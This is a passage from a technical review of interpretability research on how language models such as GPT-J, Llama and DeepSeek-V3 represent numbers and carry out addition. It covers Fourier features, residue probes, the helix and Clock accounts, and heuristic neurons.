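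Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, went on to the layers above the embeddings. Their probe scores each candidate number *n* with a set of waves

$$a_j \sin(\phi_j + f_j n),$$

and training sets the strength $a_j$, the shift $\phi_j$ and the frequency $f_j$ of each wave. Unlike Levy and Geva, the researchers therefore did not choose a base in advance. They tested the probe on numbers it had not seen in training, inside ordinary text such as recipes and medical records. It was more than 90% accurate in most cases, and its weakest results came mainly from the first and last layers.

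They also compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the largest number that gave perfect agreement, so the exact figure isn't very meaningful, but the models agreed much less on a sample of ordinary word pieces.

Štefánik and colleagues claim that the pattern is nearly universal, but they left out models with more than 30 billion parameters. Their claim therefore doesn't cover the one known exception, OLMo 2 32B, which Kadlčík and colleagues had already found.

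When a model was about to get a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers also pushed its activations towards the wave pattern of the correct answer. With the best settings, this corrected up to 30% of the errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Later layers can evidently use a number in this form. But the researchers supplied the correct answer, so the result doesn't show how a model would compute it.

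It is less clear whether the operands and the answer share a format. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a Llama-3.2-1B finetuned on arithmetic. At the answer position, a linear probe could read the last digits of both operands but hardly anything about the last digit of the sum. Štefánik and colleagues could recover sums almost every time from a Llama model of similar size using their wave-based probe. The results may differ because of the probes or the finetuning.

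### When a repeating pattern is readable

A decimal digit is itself a repeating feature: the units digit repeats every 10 numbers and the tens digit every 100. To find such patterns without choosing a base first, researchers compute a Fourier spectrum. Let $e(n)$ be the embedding of the number *n*, for *n* from 0 to *N* − 1. The spectrum gives, for each frequency $\nu$, the power

$$P(\nu) = \frac{1}{N}\left( \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\cos 2\pi\nu n \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert \sum_n e(n)\sin 2\pi\nu n \Big\rVert^2 \right).$$

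The power at frequency $\nu$ measures how strongly the embeddings rise and fall in a wave that repeats every $1/\nu$ numbers. A spike at period *T* means that the power at $\nu = 1/T$ is higher than at the frequencies on either side.

A spike at period 10 does not guarantee that *n* mod 10 can be read from the embeddings. The LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained had the spike without a readable residue. They prove a theorem to explain how this can happen. For a period *T* that divides *N*, let $\Phi_T$ be the total power at the frequencies 1/*T*, 2/*T* and so on up to (*T* − 1)/*T*. If we group the numbers by their residue mod *T* and average the embeddings in each group, then $\Phi_T / N$ is exactly the variance among these *T* averages.

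The theorem's conclusion is therefore that a linear probe cannot beat chance if $\Phi_T$ is zero, because all the averages then coincide. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. Suppose four even numbers have the embeddings −3, 1, 1, 1 and four odd numbers have 3, −1, −1, −1. Both averages are 0, yet a probe that classifies every positive value as even and every negative value as odd is right for six of the eight numbers. Equal averages do rule out a perfect linear probe, since groups on opposite sides of a linear boundary can't have the same average.

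The other half of the theorem is that even a large $\Phi_T$ doesn't make the residue readable. Fu and colleagues use an embedding with only one dimension,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod T) + B \left\lfloor \frac{n}{T} \right\rfloor,$$

where the last term counts how many whole *T*s fit into *n*. They take *T* = 10, *A* = 5 and the numbers from 0 to 999. With *B* = 0.03, every number ending in 7 lands between 35 and 38 and every number ending in 8 between 40 and 43, so nine cuts along the line sort the numbers perfectly by last digit. With *B* = 31, the numbers 26, 30, 27 and 31 land next to each other at 92, 93, 97 and 98. All the endings are now mixed together, and a linear probe, which can cut the line into at most ten stretches, does little better than guess. The power at period 10 is the same in both cases, because a larger *B* moves all ten averages by the same amount.

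The formal proof uses even larger values of *B*, above 45 in this example, where the spike fades. At *B* = 50 the formula reduces to $e(n) = 5n$, a plain number line, with no peak at period 10 because the neighbouring frequencies are about as strong. The theorem therefore applies to power at a period, not to visible peaks, so the LSTM is better evidence that a genuine spike can be useless. A spike can be useless because a spectrum averages over the hundred numbers that share a last digit, whereas a probe has to classify each number separately.

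### Residues in pretrained models

To see which residues are readable in practice, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the number embeddings of eight pretrained models and tested them on held-out numbers. They report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for guessing:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}.$$

A score of 0% is chance and 100% is perfect. The two Mamba models in the table are a newer kind of recurrent network, not transformers.

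| Model | mod 2 | mod 3 | mod 4 | mod 5 | mod 7 | mod 8 | mod 9 | mod 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 99.4 | −3.5 | 64.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 36.9 | −6.9 | 99.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 99.8 | −10.4 | 77.6 | 98.4 | −12.8 | 32.0 | −8.7 | 99.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 95.7 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 30.6 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100.0 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 99.9 | −10.1 | 53.6 | −1.1 | 99.9 |
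| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | 100.0 | −8.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 | 99.9 |

Probes read the residues mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly in every model. In Llama-3-8B they also read the residue mod 3 almost perfectly, but they are at or near chance on mod 7 and mod 9. DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest of the eight models with 671 billion parameters, scores 84 on mod 7, 95 on mod 8 and 92 on mod 9. Its mod 7 score means that the probe is right about 87% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

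A probe can read *n* mod 7 and *n* mod 9 from DeepSeek-V3's embeddings, and the last decimal digit gives no information about either, so not all models represent numbers only in decimal terms. The evidence is still consistent with a weaker claim, that only the decimal residues appear in every model. It's hard to tell what made DeepSeek-V3 different. Fu and colleagues mention scale and newer models, but the effects of the two can't be separated with only one model of that size. Larger models also don't always do better, since Mamba-2.8B beats the much larger Falcon-Mamba-7B on mod 3.

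Fu and colleagues also probed seven of the models, all except DeepSeek-V3, on numbers up to 999,999, reading from a middle layer at the last token. Mod 2, 5, 10 and 100 again came out near perfect, and mod 7 was at chance in every model. The near-perfect results are less impressive than they look, because most numbers in that range have six digits, and for Llama-3 the last token of a six-digit number is its last three digits. That token alone determines *n* mod 100, while *n* mod 7 also depends on the first three digits.

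### What decimal digits give away

Some residues are much easier than others to work out from decimal digits. Call the digits $d_0, d_1, d_2, \dots$ from the right, so that

$$n = d_0 + 10\,d_1 + 100\,d_2 + 1000\,d_3 + \dots$$

To find *n* mod *m*, one can replace each power of ten by its own residue mod *m*. For *m* = 8, ten leaves 2, a hundred leaves 4, and a thousand leaves nothing because 8 divides 1,000. Therefore

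$$n \bmod 8 = (d_0 + 2d_1 + 4d_2) \bmod 8,$$

and the digits beyond the hundreds don't matter. For 347 this gives 7 + 8 + 12 = 27, which leaves 3. The same method gives the multipliers for other residues:

| Residue | Units | Tens | Hundreds | Thousands | Digits needed | Result for 347 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mod 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | last one | 2 |
| mod 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | last two | 3 |
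| mod 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | last three | 3 |
| mod 16 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 8 | last four | 11 |
| mod 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all (digit sum) | 2 |
| mod 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | all (digit sum) | 5 |
| mod 11 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | all (alternating sum) | 6 |
| mod 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | all, with irregular multipliers | 4 |

A number and the sum of its digits have the same remainder when divided by 9, because every power of ten leaves a remainder of 1. For 11, the digits are alternately added and subtracted, starting from the ones digit, because ten is one less than eleven and its powers therefore alternate between 1 and −1 mod 11.

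The probe scores partly follow this order. In all eight models, mod 4, which needs two digits, scores higher than mod 8, which needs three, and mod 7 scores lowest. But the number of digits can't be the whole explanation, since mod 3 and mod 9 use the same digit sum and Llama-3-8B scores 99.8 on mod 3 and 10.5 on mod 9. Information about mod 4 also accounts for some of the mod 8 scores. A probe that identified *n* mod 4 perfectly and guessed between the two remaining options would score 43 on mod 8, and Llama-3.2-3B, which scores 98.8 on mod 4, reaches only 53.6 on mod 8.

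Llama-3-8B's high score on mod 3 also means that its embeddings must contain features that combine digits. A linear probe adds up separate evidence from each feature it reads. If the embedding only listed the digits, the probe would have to give "the tens digit is 1" a fixed weight, but what that digit implies for *n* mod 3 depends on the units digit. For example, 11 leaves a remainder of 2, while 12 leaves 0. No fixed weights can get every case right. The description of the embeddings as digit circles is therefore incomplete, even for a model that fails on mod 7 and mod 9.

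Fu and colleagues did not probe the pretrained models for *n* mod 11 or *n* mod 16, so it is unknown how readable those residues are. Levy and Geva tried base 11 but not base 16.

### A base-8 numeral in a decimal representation

All these probes measure properties of the number a numeral stands for in decimal, and nobody in these studies told the model that "25" was a base-8 numeral. Levy and Geva's low score for base 8 means that Llama 3 doesn't represent twenty-five as a 3 and a 1, its digits in base 8. But adding "25" and "16" column by column in base 8 requires the digits as written, such as the 2 and the 5 in "25". The model's decimal digit features supply these, so a decimal representation of the operands is no obstacle to adding digit by digit.

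Missing residues in the embeddings could make arithmetic in other bases harder for a model that converts the numbers to decimal first. For 25+16, such a model gets a decimal sum of 35 if the numbers are in base 8, or 38 if they are in base 9. To write the last digit, it must then find 35 mod 8 or 38 mod 9. DeepSeek-V3's embeddings contain residues mod 8 and mod 9 in readable form. Llama-3-8B's embeddings contain residues mod 8 only partly and residues mod 9 hardly at all, so Llama-3-8B would have to compute them in later layers.

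## Adding with periodic features

If a model stores numbers as points on circles, it can add them by adding angles, much as you can find the time five hours after nine o'clock by turning the hour hand of a clock. This method works with any period. The main evidence that language models do something like this comes from two studies, both of which found periods related to base ten.

### A sum worked with angles

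For a period *T*, the number *n* becomes the angle $2\pi n/T$, which makes one full turn for every *T* numbers. Adding the angles of two numbers gives the angle of their sum:

$$\frac{2\pi a}{T} + \frac{2\pi b}{T} = \frac{2\pi (a+b)}{T}.$$

Whole turns make no difference to where the hand points, so the resulting angle fixes only the residue of *a* + *b* mod *T*. For 25+16 in base ten, with the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, the angles in degrees are:

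| Period | Angle of 25 | Angle of 16 | Combined angle | What it fixes about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 0 | 180 | It is odd |
| 5 | 0 | 72 | 72 | It leaves 1 when divided by 5 |
| 10 | 180 | 216 | 396 − 360 = 36 | It ends in 1 |
| 100 | 90 | 57.6 | 147.6 | It is 41, if the angle is exact |

When the ones digits sum to ten or more, the period-10 angle wraps around past zero and the period-100 angle already includes the extra ten, so there is no separate carry step.

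The period-100 circle would be enough to identify any sum below 100 if it were perfectly precise. But neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so an error of 10 degrees can turn 41 into roughly 44. On the period-10 circle, neighbours are 36 degrees apart, so the same error still leaves the position closest to 1. The number ending in 1 that is closest to 44 is 41. The period-100 circle therefore only has to be accurate to within about five, because the shorter periods determine the last digit.

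To turn the angles into an answer, a model can give each candidate *m* a score for how well it agrees with the combined angles. If *s* is the sum, a simple version with equal weights is

$$S(m) = \sum_{T} \cos\frac{2\pi (m - s)}{T}.$$

| Candidate | T = 100 | T = 10 | T = 5 | T = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 42 | 0.998 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
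| 43 | 0.992 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| 46 | 0.951 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.05 |
| 51 | 0.809 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.81 |
| 91 | −1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The period-100 wave alone puts 41 ahead of 42 by only 0.002. Adding periods 2, 5 and 10 increases the lead to almost 3. Most of the increase comes from periods 2 and 5, because their waves drop more from one integer to the next, even though *n* mod 10 already determines *n* mod 2 and *n* mod 5. The closest rivals are now 31 and 51, so when a model that adds this way makes a mistake, it should most often be off by ten. These four periods also can't distinguish 41 from 141. To do that, a model needs a longer period or some representation of the number's magnitude.

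Combining the angles takes more than adding two vectors. A model stores an angle $\theta$ as the pair $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and the rule for the cosine of a sum contains products:

$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b.$$

If attention heads just copy both numbers' cosine-sine pairs into the same part of the residual stream, the pairs add up to an arrow halfway between the two. For 25 and 16 on the period-10 circle, that arrow points to 198 degrees, or 5.5, which is half of 5 + 6. A nonlinear step still has to double the angle or multiply the cosines and sines, and the MLP layers are the obvious place for it.

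### Rough size and exact residues in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for such waves in GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They finetuned it on questions like "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260 so that every operand and answer was a single token. The finetuned model answered 99.74% of the held-out questions correctly.

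The researchers first applied the model's final readout to the residual stream at earlier layers, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one. They then applied the readout to the output of each attention and MLP layer separately. Some layers raised the scores of all numbers close to the correct answer, which the researchers call approximation. Others raised the scores of all numbers with the correct residue for some modulus, which they call classification. For 15+93 = 108, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers, and attention in layer 40 favoured numbers with the right residues mod 5 and mod 10.

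A Fourier transform of these scores showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. At whole numbers, a wave with period 2.5 repeats every 5, so it also encodes *n* mod 5. In the 15+93 example, the five strongest waves in the final scores were enough to produce a peak at 108.

To test whether the waves matter, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the layers' outputs. They drew the line between long and short at a period of about 10, with 10 itself on the short side. The accuracies after filtering, in per cent, were:

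| Waves removed | From attention and MLP layers | From attention layers only | From MLP layers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 5.9 | 99.1 | 35.9 |
| Short periods | 27.1 | 78.4 | 98.1 |

They think MLP layers mainly find the rough size of the answer and attention layers mainly find its residues. The model's errors fit this interpretation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but still got the units digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

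But the roles of the attention and MLP layers overlap. Removing the short waves lowers accuracy by 21 points if they are removed only from the attention layers, by less than 2 if only from the MLP layers, and by 73 if from both. So the MLP layers carry residues too, and these seem to compensate for much of the loss when the attention layers' residues are missing. The same happens to a lesser degree with the long waves, and in the final conference version Zhou and colleagues add that attention layers also contribute to approximation.

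The filter can also miss a wave, because it removes only the part of a layer's output that would directly affect the model's final readout. An MLP layer could compute a residue and write it in a form that only later layers can use, and the filter would not remove it. If an attention layer then passed the residue on to the output, the attention layer would appear to have computed it.

In a further test, the researchers kept only one wave at a time. With only the period-2 wave, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the period-520 wave, which is long enough to distinguish every possible answer, more than 96% of the answers were wrong, but they clustered around the correct ones. Nearby numbers were hard to distinguish on the period-100 circle in the worked sum too, on a smaller scale.

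### The same network without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL from random weights on the addition questions. It reached 94.44% accuracy, and all its answers were within 2 of the correct one. Its embeddings and layer outputs had no short-period peaks. A transformer can therefore add fairly well without these short-period features, by closely approximating the size of the answer.

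The benefit of the features is clearer in the smaller GPT-2, which got only 53.95% of the sums right when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it the number embeddings of a pretrained model, froze them and trained everything else from scratch, it reached 100% with each of five random seeds. In the conference version, Zhou and colleagues show that the periodic features then also appear in the outputs of most layers.

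Every number up to 520 is one symbol in these questions, so training on this addition task alone would not favor period 10 over period 8. The decimal periods came from the pretrained embeddings, and the rest of the network learned to add using them.

It is less certain how far the result extends to models not finetuned on addition. GPT-J and Phi-2, two open models, show the same periods in their layers' outputs when they add after seeing four solved examples. When they are wrong, the error is a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases for GPT-J and 73% for Phi-2. All of the errors GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 make are multiples of 10, which Zhou and colleagues take as a hint that closed models work the same way. This is weak evidence, because a model that added column by column and got the tens digit wrong would also miss by a multiple of 10. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations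 of Numbers* gives a further reason for doubt in OLMo 2 32B, the known exception to the usual wave pattern.

### The helix and the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models, without finetuning them, on adding two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

They propose that a model represents a number *a* by its size together with its angle on several circles:

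$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right].$$

A matrix fitted by regression maps these values to the residual stream. With one circle, the points lie along a rising spiral, so the paper calls the shape a helix. It uses the same name when there are four circles.

The periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The researchers chose the first three because the spectrum of GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 359 has clear spikes there. The choice of 100 is partly an assumption. The signal at that period was strong, but the researchers distrusted long periods in the spectrum, and they say they also chose 100 because our number system is base ten.

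To check that a model uses this shape, they took the helix's version of the first operand in the original sum, patched it into a sum with a different first operand, and measured how much the score of the original sum's answer rose. The table gives the largest rise at any layer of GPT-J.

| What they patched in | Numbers used to describe the operand | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own activations | all | 8.34 |
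| Helix (size and four circles) | 9 | 7.21 |
| Four circles without size | 8 | 6.83 |
| The nine directions of greatest variation | 9 | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in *a* | 9 | 3.09 |

The helix recovered most of the effect of the real activations, and dropping the size term made little difference. The polynomial, which has as many terms but no repeating part, did less than half as well. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula can't fit just any data. Removing the helix from the residual stream damaged addition about as much as removing the whole vector at that layer.

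The helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on other tasks, namely whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving *x* − *a* = 0. The models therefore probably store some information about numbers that the helix leaves out.

For the addition itself, Kantamneni and Tegmark propose the "Clock" algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier in one-layer transformers trained on modular addition. In GPT-J it would run as follows:

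1. The residual streams at the two operands hold a helix for *a* and a helix for *b*.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for *a* + *b*.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, read that helix and raise the matching answer.

Patching supports the outline. Of GPT-J's 448 attention heads, 20 account for 84% of the effect of patching all of them. Eleven of those mainly carry the operands, five send the finished sum to the output, and four do some of both. At some layers, the nine values of the helix for *a* + *b* describe the last token's residual stream better than the 27 directions of greatest variation do. GPT-J could still answer 80% of the prompts when the researchers replaced all but about 1% of the MLP neurons with their average values. The inputs to the remaining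 neurons rise and fall with *a* + *b*, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100.

This gives the layers different jobs from the ones in Zhou and colleagues' account, where attention did most of the residue computation. That may simply be because the models differ. But the filter's blind spot could also explain it, because the five heads that pass on a finished sum would appear, from the output alone, to compute residues that the MLPs had already worked out.

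### What the fit leaves open

Kantamneni and Tegmark show that a helix for *a* + *b* appears after the helices for *a* and *b* arrive, but they could not isolate the step that produces it. They suspect that the model multiplies sines and cosines, as in the cosine rule above. However, a set of neurons that each respond to certain combinations of operands could produce the same helix without such products. Their evidence that the model represents the sum periodically is therefore stronger than their evidence that it computes the sum with the Clock.

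The helix for a single operand works well in GPT-J, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. The helix for the sum is a weaker fit in Llama than in the other two, even though Llama is by far the best of the three at adding. The researchers suggest that Llama's different type of MLP allows other methods, perhaps alongside the Clock. Feucht and colleagues later found 28 neurons in Llama that write the sum to periodic features, so these features do play some part in its addition.

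When GPT-J gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too small in 45.7% of cases and 10 too large in 27.9%. In the worked sum, too, the strongest alternatives to 41 were 31 and 51. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J makes these errors when reading the answer off the helix. If it were losing carries instead, the answers that are 10 too small would come mostly from sums whose units digits add up to ten or more, and they don't. The researchers also attribute the excess of small answers to a general tendency in GPT-J to score smaller numbers higher.

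They also examined why a model would use circles rather than add along a straight line. A line fits GPT-J's number representations very closely ($R^2 = 0.997$), yet adding along it gives the right answer to fewer than 20% of sums below 100, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself, because a small error in position gives a neighbouring number. This is a reason for a model to use short periods, but it doesn't explain why those periods are 2, 5 and 10.

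### Where ten comes in

Adding numbers as angles does not depend on base ten. Addition in base 8 could use the periods 8 and 64. For example, 25+16 in base 8 is 21+14 in decimal. On the period-8 circle, these numbers are at 225 and 270 degrees. The angles add up to 495 degrees, or 135 after subtracting a full turn, which gives a last digit of 3. On the period-64 circle, the angles are about 118.1 and 78.8 degrees. They add up to 196.9 degrees, which corresponds to 35 in decimal, or 43 in base 8. Even decimal sums don't need decimal periods, since the remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 together identify any whole number from 0 to 1,000.

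Engineers who build periodic features by hand have to choose the periods. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) describes FoNE, an encoding that represents each number with sines and cosines in base 10, and notes that addition is a simple local operation on such encodings. The number encoder in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* uses powers of ten from a thousandth to a trillion "by default". Both methods could use eight instead of ten without any other change.

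Base ten affects addition in a pretrained model through the periods learned in training. It also has an effect earlier, when the model reads the numeral, because the embedding of "25" encodes the angles for twenty-five. A model that converts from base 8 would have to rotate "25" back by the angle for four and "16" back by the angle for two before adding. Decimal periods would then work for computing the sum, but not for reading off its residue mod 8.

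### The control that neither study ran

Showing that a model depends on decimal periods in particular requires comparing them with other periods. Both studies covered other periods, because a Fourier spectrum includes many at once. Zhou and colleagues' spectrum contains every period 520/*k*, which includes 8 exactly and comes close to 7 and 9. Kantamneni and Tegmark used 360 numbers because 360 has many divisors, including 3, 8 and 9, so these periods had as good a chance of showing up as 10 did. The choice matters, because the spike at period 2 vanished when they used 361 numbers. In both studies, the short-period spikes were at decimal periods.

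Neither study intervened on non-decimal periods separately. Zhou and colleagues removed all short waves together, decimal and non-decimal, so their results show that short periods matter, but not that 2, 5 and 10 in particular do. Their procedure for one extra set of questions converts numbers "to the specified base", but they report results only for base 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with circles alone, a polynomial, the directions of greatest variation and a shuffled helix, but not with a helix that had periods such as 2, 4, 8 and 64. The polynomial comes closest to such a control because it captures a number's size without any residues. A base-8 helix might well score about as low as the polynomial.

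The missing comparison would take little compute. Feucht and colleagues have since done part of it for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained probes for every period up to 150 and could reliably recover only 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neither study asked a model to add in another base, so it remains unknown whether a model uses the same circular representations when told that "25" is octal.

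## Heuristic neurons and digit-by-digit circuits

Research on periodic features shows that the MLP layers take in a representation of each operand and produce a representation of the total, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in between. Other researchers have looked for that step in single neurons and in groups of neurons. They describe what they found in terms of ranges, last digits and digit positions, which depend on base ten to very different degrees.

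### Finding the neurons that add

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J without finetuning them. They prompted the models with bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four operations with operands up to 300. To find which components matter, they patched in the activations of single attention heads and MLP layers from another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards that problem's answer.

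In Llama-3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. The three that matter in every operation copy the first operand, the operator and the second operand, respectively, to the "=" sign. The circuit worked just as well when these heads' source tokens were blocked from receiving anything from earlier tokens, so the operands arrive at the "=" sign separately, before any addition. A linear probe could read the answer at the "=" sign only from layer 16 onwards, so the addition must happen in the MLPs of the model's second half.

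The researchers then patched single neurons. About 200 per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep the model's preference for the right answer when the researchers replaced the rest with average values. They measured this by "faithfulness", which compares the raw score of the correct answer with the highest score of any token. The circuit of attention heads and whole MLP layers reached 0.96 out of 1. This is not the same as 96% accuracy, because the circuit still gets a problem wrong when the correct answer scores just below another token.

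### Which heuristics need base ten

Each important neuron fires on some pattern in the problem, and many of these neurons then raise the scores of answers that fit their pattern. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the score of 158. Many other neurons with different patterns do the same, and together they give 158 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

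They sorted the neurons automatically. For each pattern, they listed the problems that fit it. They then listed the same number of problems on which a neuron was most active or contributed most to the right answer, and counted a match if the two lists overlapped by at least 60%. For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one pattern. The following examples come from Llama-3-8B.

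| Type | Example | Does the pattern need base ten? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 | No, it concerns size |
| Identical operands | A number minus itself; raises 0 | No |
| Several results | Divisions with the result 1, 2, 7 or 8 | No, it is a list of values |
| Remainder after division by 5 | Additions with an operand that leaves 2 | No, but the last decimal digit gives it away |
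| Remainder after division by 8 | Subtractions with a result divisible by 8 | No, and the last decimal digit isn't enough |
| Digit pattern | Additions with a 6 in the tens place of the result | Yes |

The range neurons in the first row need no base in principle, but some of the actual ones seem to respond to leading decimal digits. One addition neuron in layer 31 matched the ranges 240–270 and 250–300, but the ten answers it raises most are exactly the numbers from 250 to 259, which fits the decimal pattern "starts with 25" as well as it fits a range. A multiplication neuron for results from 150 to 180 also raises "16" and "17", which are far below 150 but share their leading digits with numbers in the 160s and 170s.

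The remainder patterns, however, show that part of the machinery isn't decimal. Nikankin and colleagues included the divisors 2 to 9, 11, 13 and 15, and a number's last decimal digit gives no information about whether it is divisible by 7, 9 or 13. They left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neuron matched those, and they counted 10 and 100 as digit patterns. Their example for 13 is a multiplication neuron whose top ten answers are all multiples of 13. But they don't report how many neurons matched each divisor, and neurons for unusual divisors may be more common in multiplication, where a factor of 13 in one operand guarantees a factor of 13 in the result.

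The neuron for multiples of 8 may have more to do with numbers that often occur together than with octal digits, although multiples of 8 do end in 0 in octal. Its top ten answers are all multiples of 16, and they include 192, 384, 576 and 768, which are familiar from computing. In any case, writing the last digit in base 8 requires all eight remainders, not only zero.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same classification to 784 addition neurons in Llama-3-8B. About 45% of the labels were digit patterns, 28% remainders and 27% ranges. These proportions are only a rough guide, since they are shares of labels rather than neurons, and one neuron can match several patterns of the same type, as the one for 250–259 did. Even so, digit patterns, which are decimal by definition, were the largest group.

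Suppose these neurons respond to the written numerals in 25+16 when the prompt asks for base 8. A range neuron for results from 30 to 60 makes both the correct answer, 43, and the decimal answer, 41, more likely. A neuron for odd results does the same, because both answers are odd. A neuron for results ending in 1 makes 41 more likely and 43 less likely. In base 9, the neuron for odd results also favors the wrong answer, because the correct answer, 42, is even.

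### Knocking out a heuristic

To check that the neurons affect the model's answers, Nikankin and colleagues set all neurons of one type to zero, for example those for an even first operand, then tested the model on 100 problems that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. On the problems that fit, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. For most types of heuristic, it fell less on the other problems.

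The researchers give two reasons why the model still got most of the affected problems right. Some neurons fail to fire on problems that fit their pattern, and every problem also draws on other types of heuristic. In a second test, they removed neurons separately for each problem, taking them from every heuristic type that the problem fits. This reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from types that the problem doesn't fit.

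In a comparison of 50 problems that Llama-3-8B answered correctly and 50 that it answered incorrectly, the incorrect ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so a shortage of heuristics doesn't explain the errors. Together, those neurons contributed slightly less to the right answer on the problems the model got wrong. However, both the difference and the sample were small, so much about the errors remains unexplained.

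The researchers also followed the heuristics through the training of Pythia-6.9B, whose intermediate versions are public. They examined the model every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000, the first version that did reasonably well at arithmetic, to the final version at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. In the intermediate versions, neurons from that final set accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution. Removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage, so there was no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

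Pythia is weak evidence for this conclusion because its final version solved only 30% of the additions and 4% of the subtractions in this range. A different method could also have appeared and disappeared before step 23,000, or could appear only in models that add well.

### A circuit for each column

*Modular Arithmetic* describes the same neurons, or at least neurons in the same layers, as more orderly, with one circuit for the units, one for the tens and one for the hundreds. Its main experiments used Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on three-digit problems. Each of these models reads and writes a three-digit number as one token, so any separation into digits must happen inside the network.

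The researchers first looked for neurons that respond to a single column of digits. The sums 157+431, 237+361 and 767+211 all have 7+1 in the units. A neuron probably belongs to the units circuit if its activity is about the same on all three sums but different when the units are, say, 2+5. A statistic called the Fisher score measures how well a neuron's activity separates the problems in this way.

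They then swapped one circuit at a time. For example, the model receives 347+231, which is 578, but its units neurons get the activity they had for 261+512, which is 773. If the columns are independent, the answer should be 573. The table shows the percentage of cases in which only the intended digit changed.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | addition | 51 | 33 | 68.5 |
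| Llama 3 8B | subtraction | 49 | 19.5 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | addition | 24 | 15 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | subtraction | 20.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | addition | 44 | 54 | 51.5 |
| OLMo 2 7B | subtraction | 64 | 53 | 54.5 |

A swap that just disturbed the network would be very unlikely to change exactly one digit out of three, so the columns must be at least partly separate. But they are not fully separate. When the researchers swapped the units circuit of Llama 3 8B during addition, the probability of the intended answer rose by 31 percentage points, and the probability of an answer with both the units and the tens changed rose by 11. The probability of the original answer fell by 79 points. About 30 of those points went to numbers that aren't any combination of the two sums' digits, so the swap often just caused a mistake.

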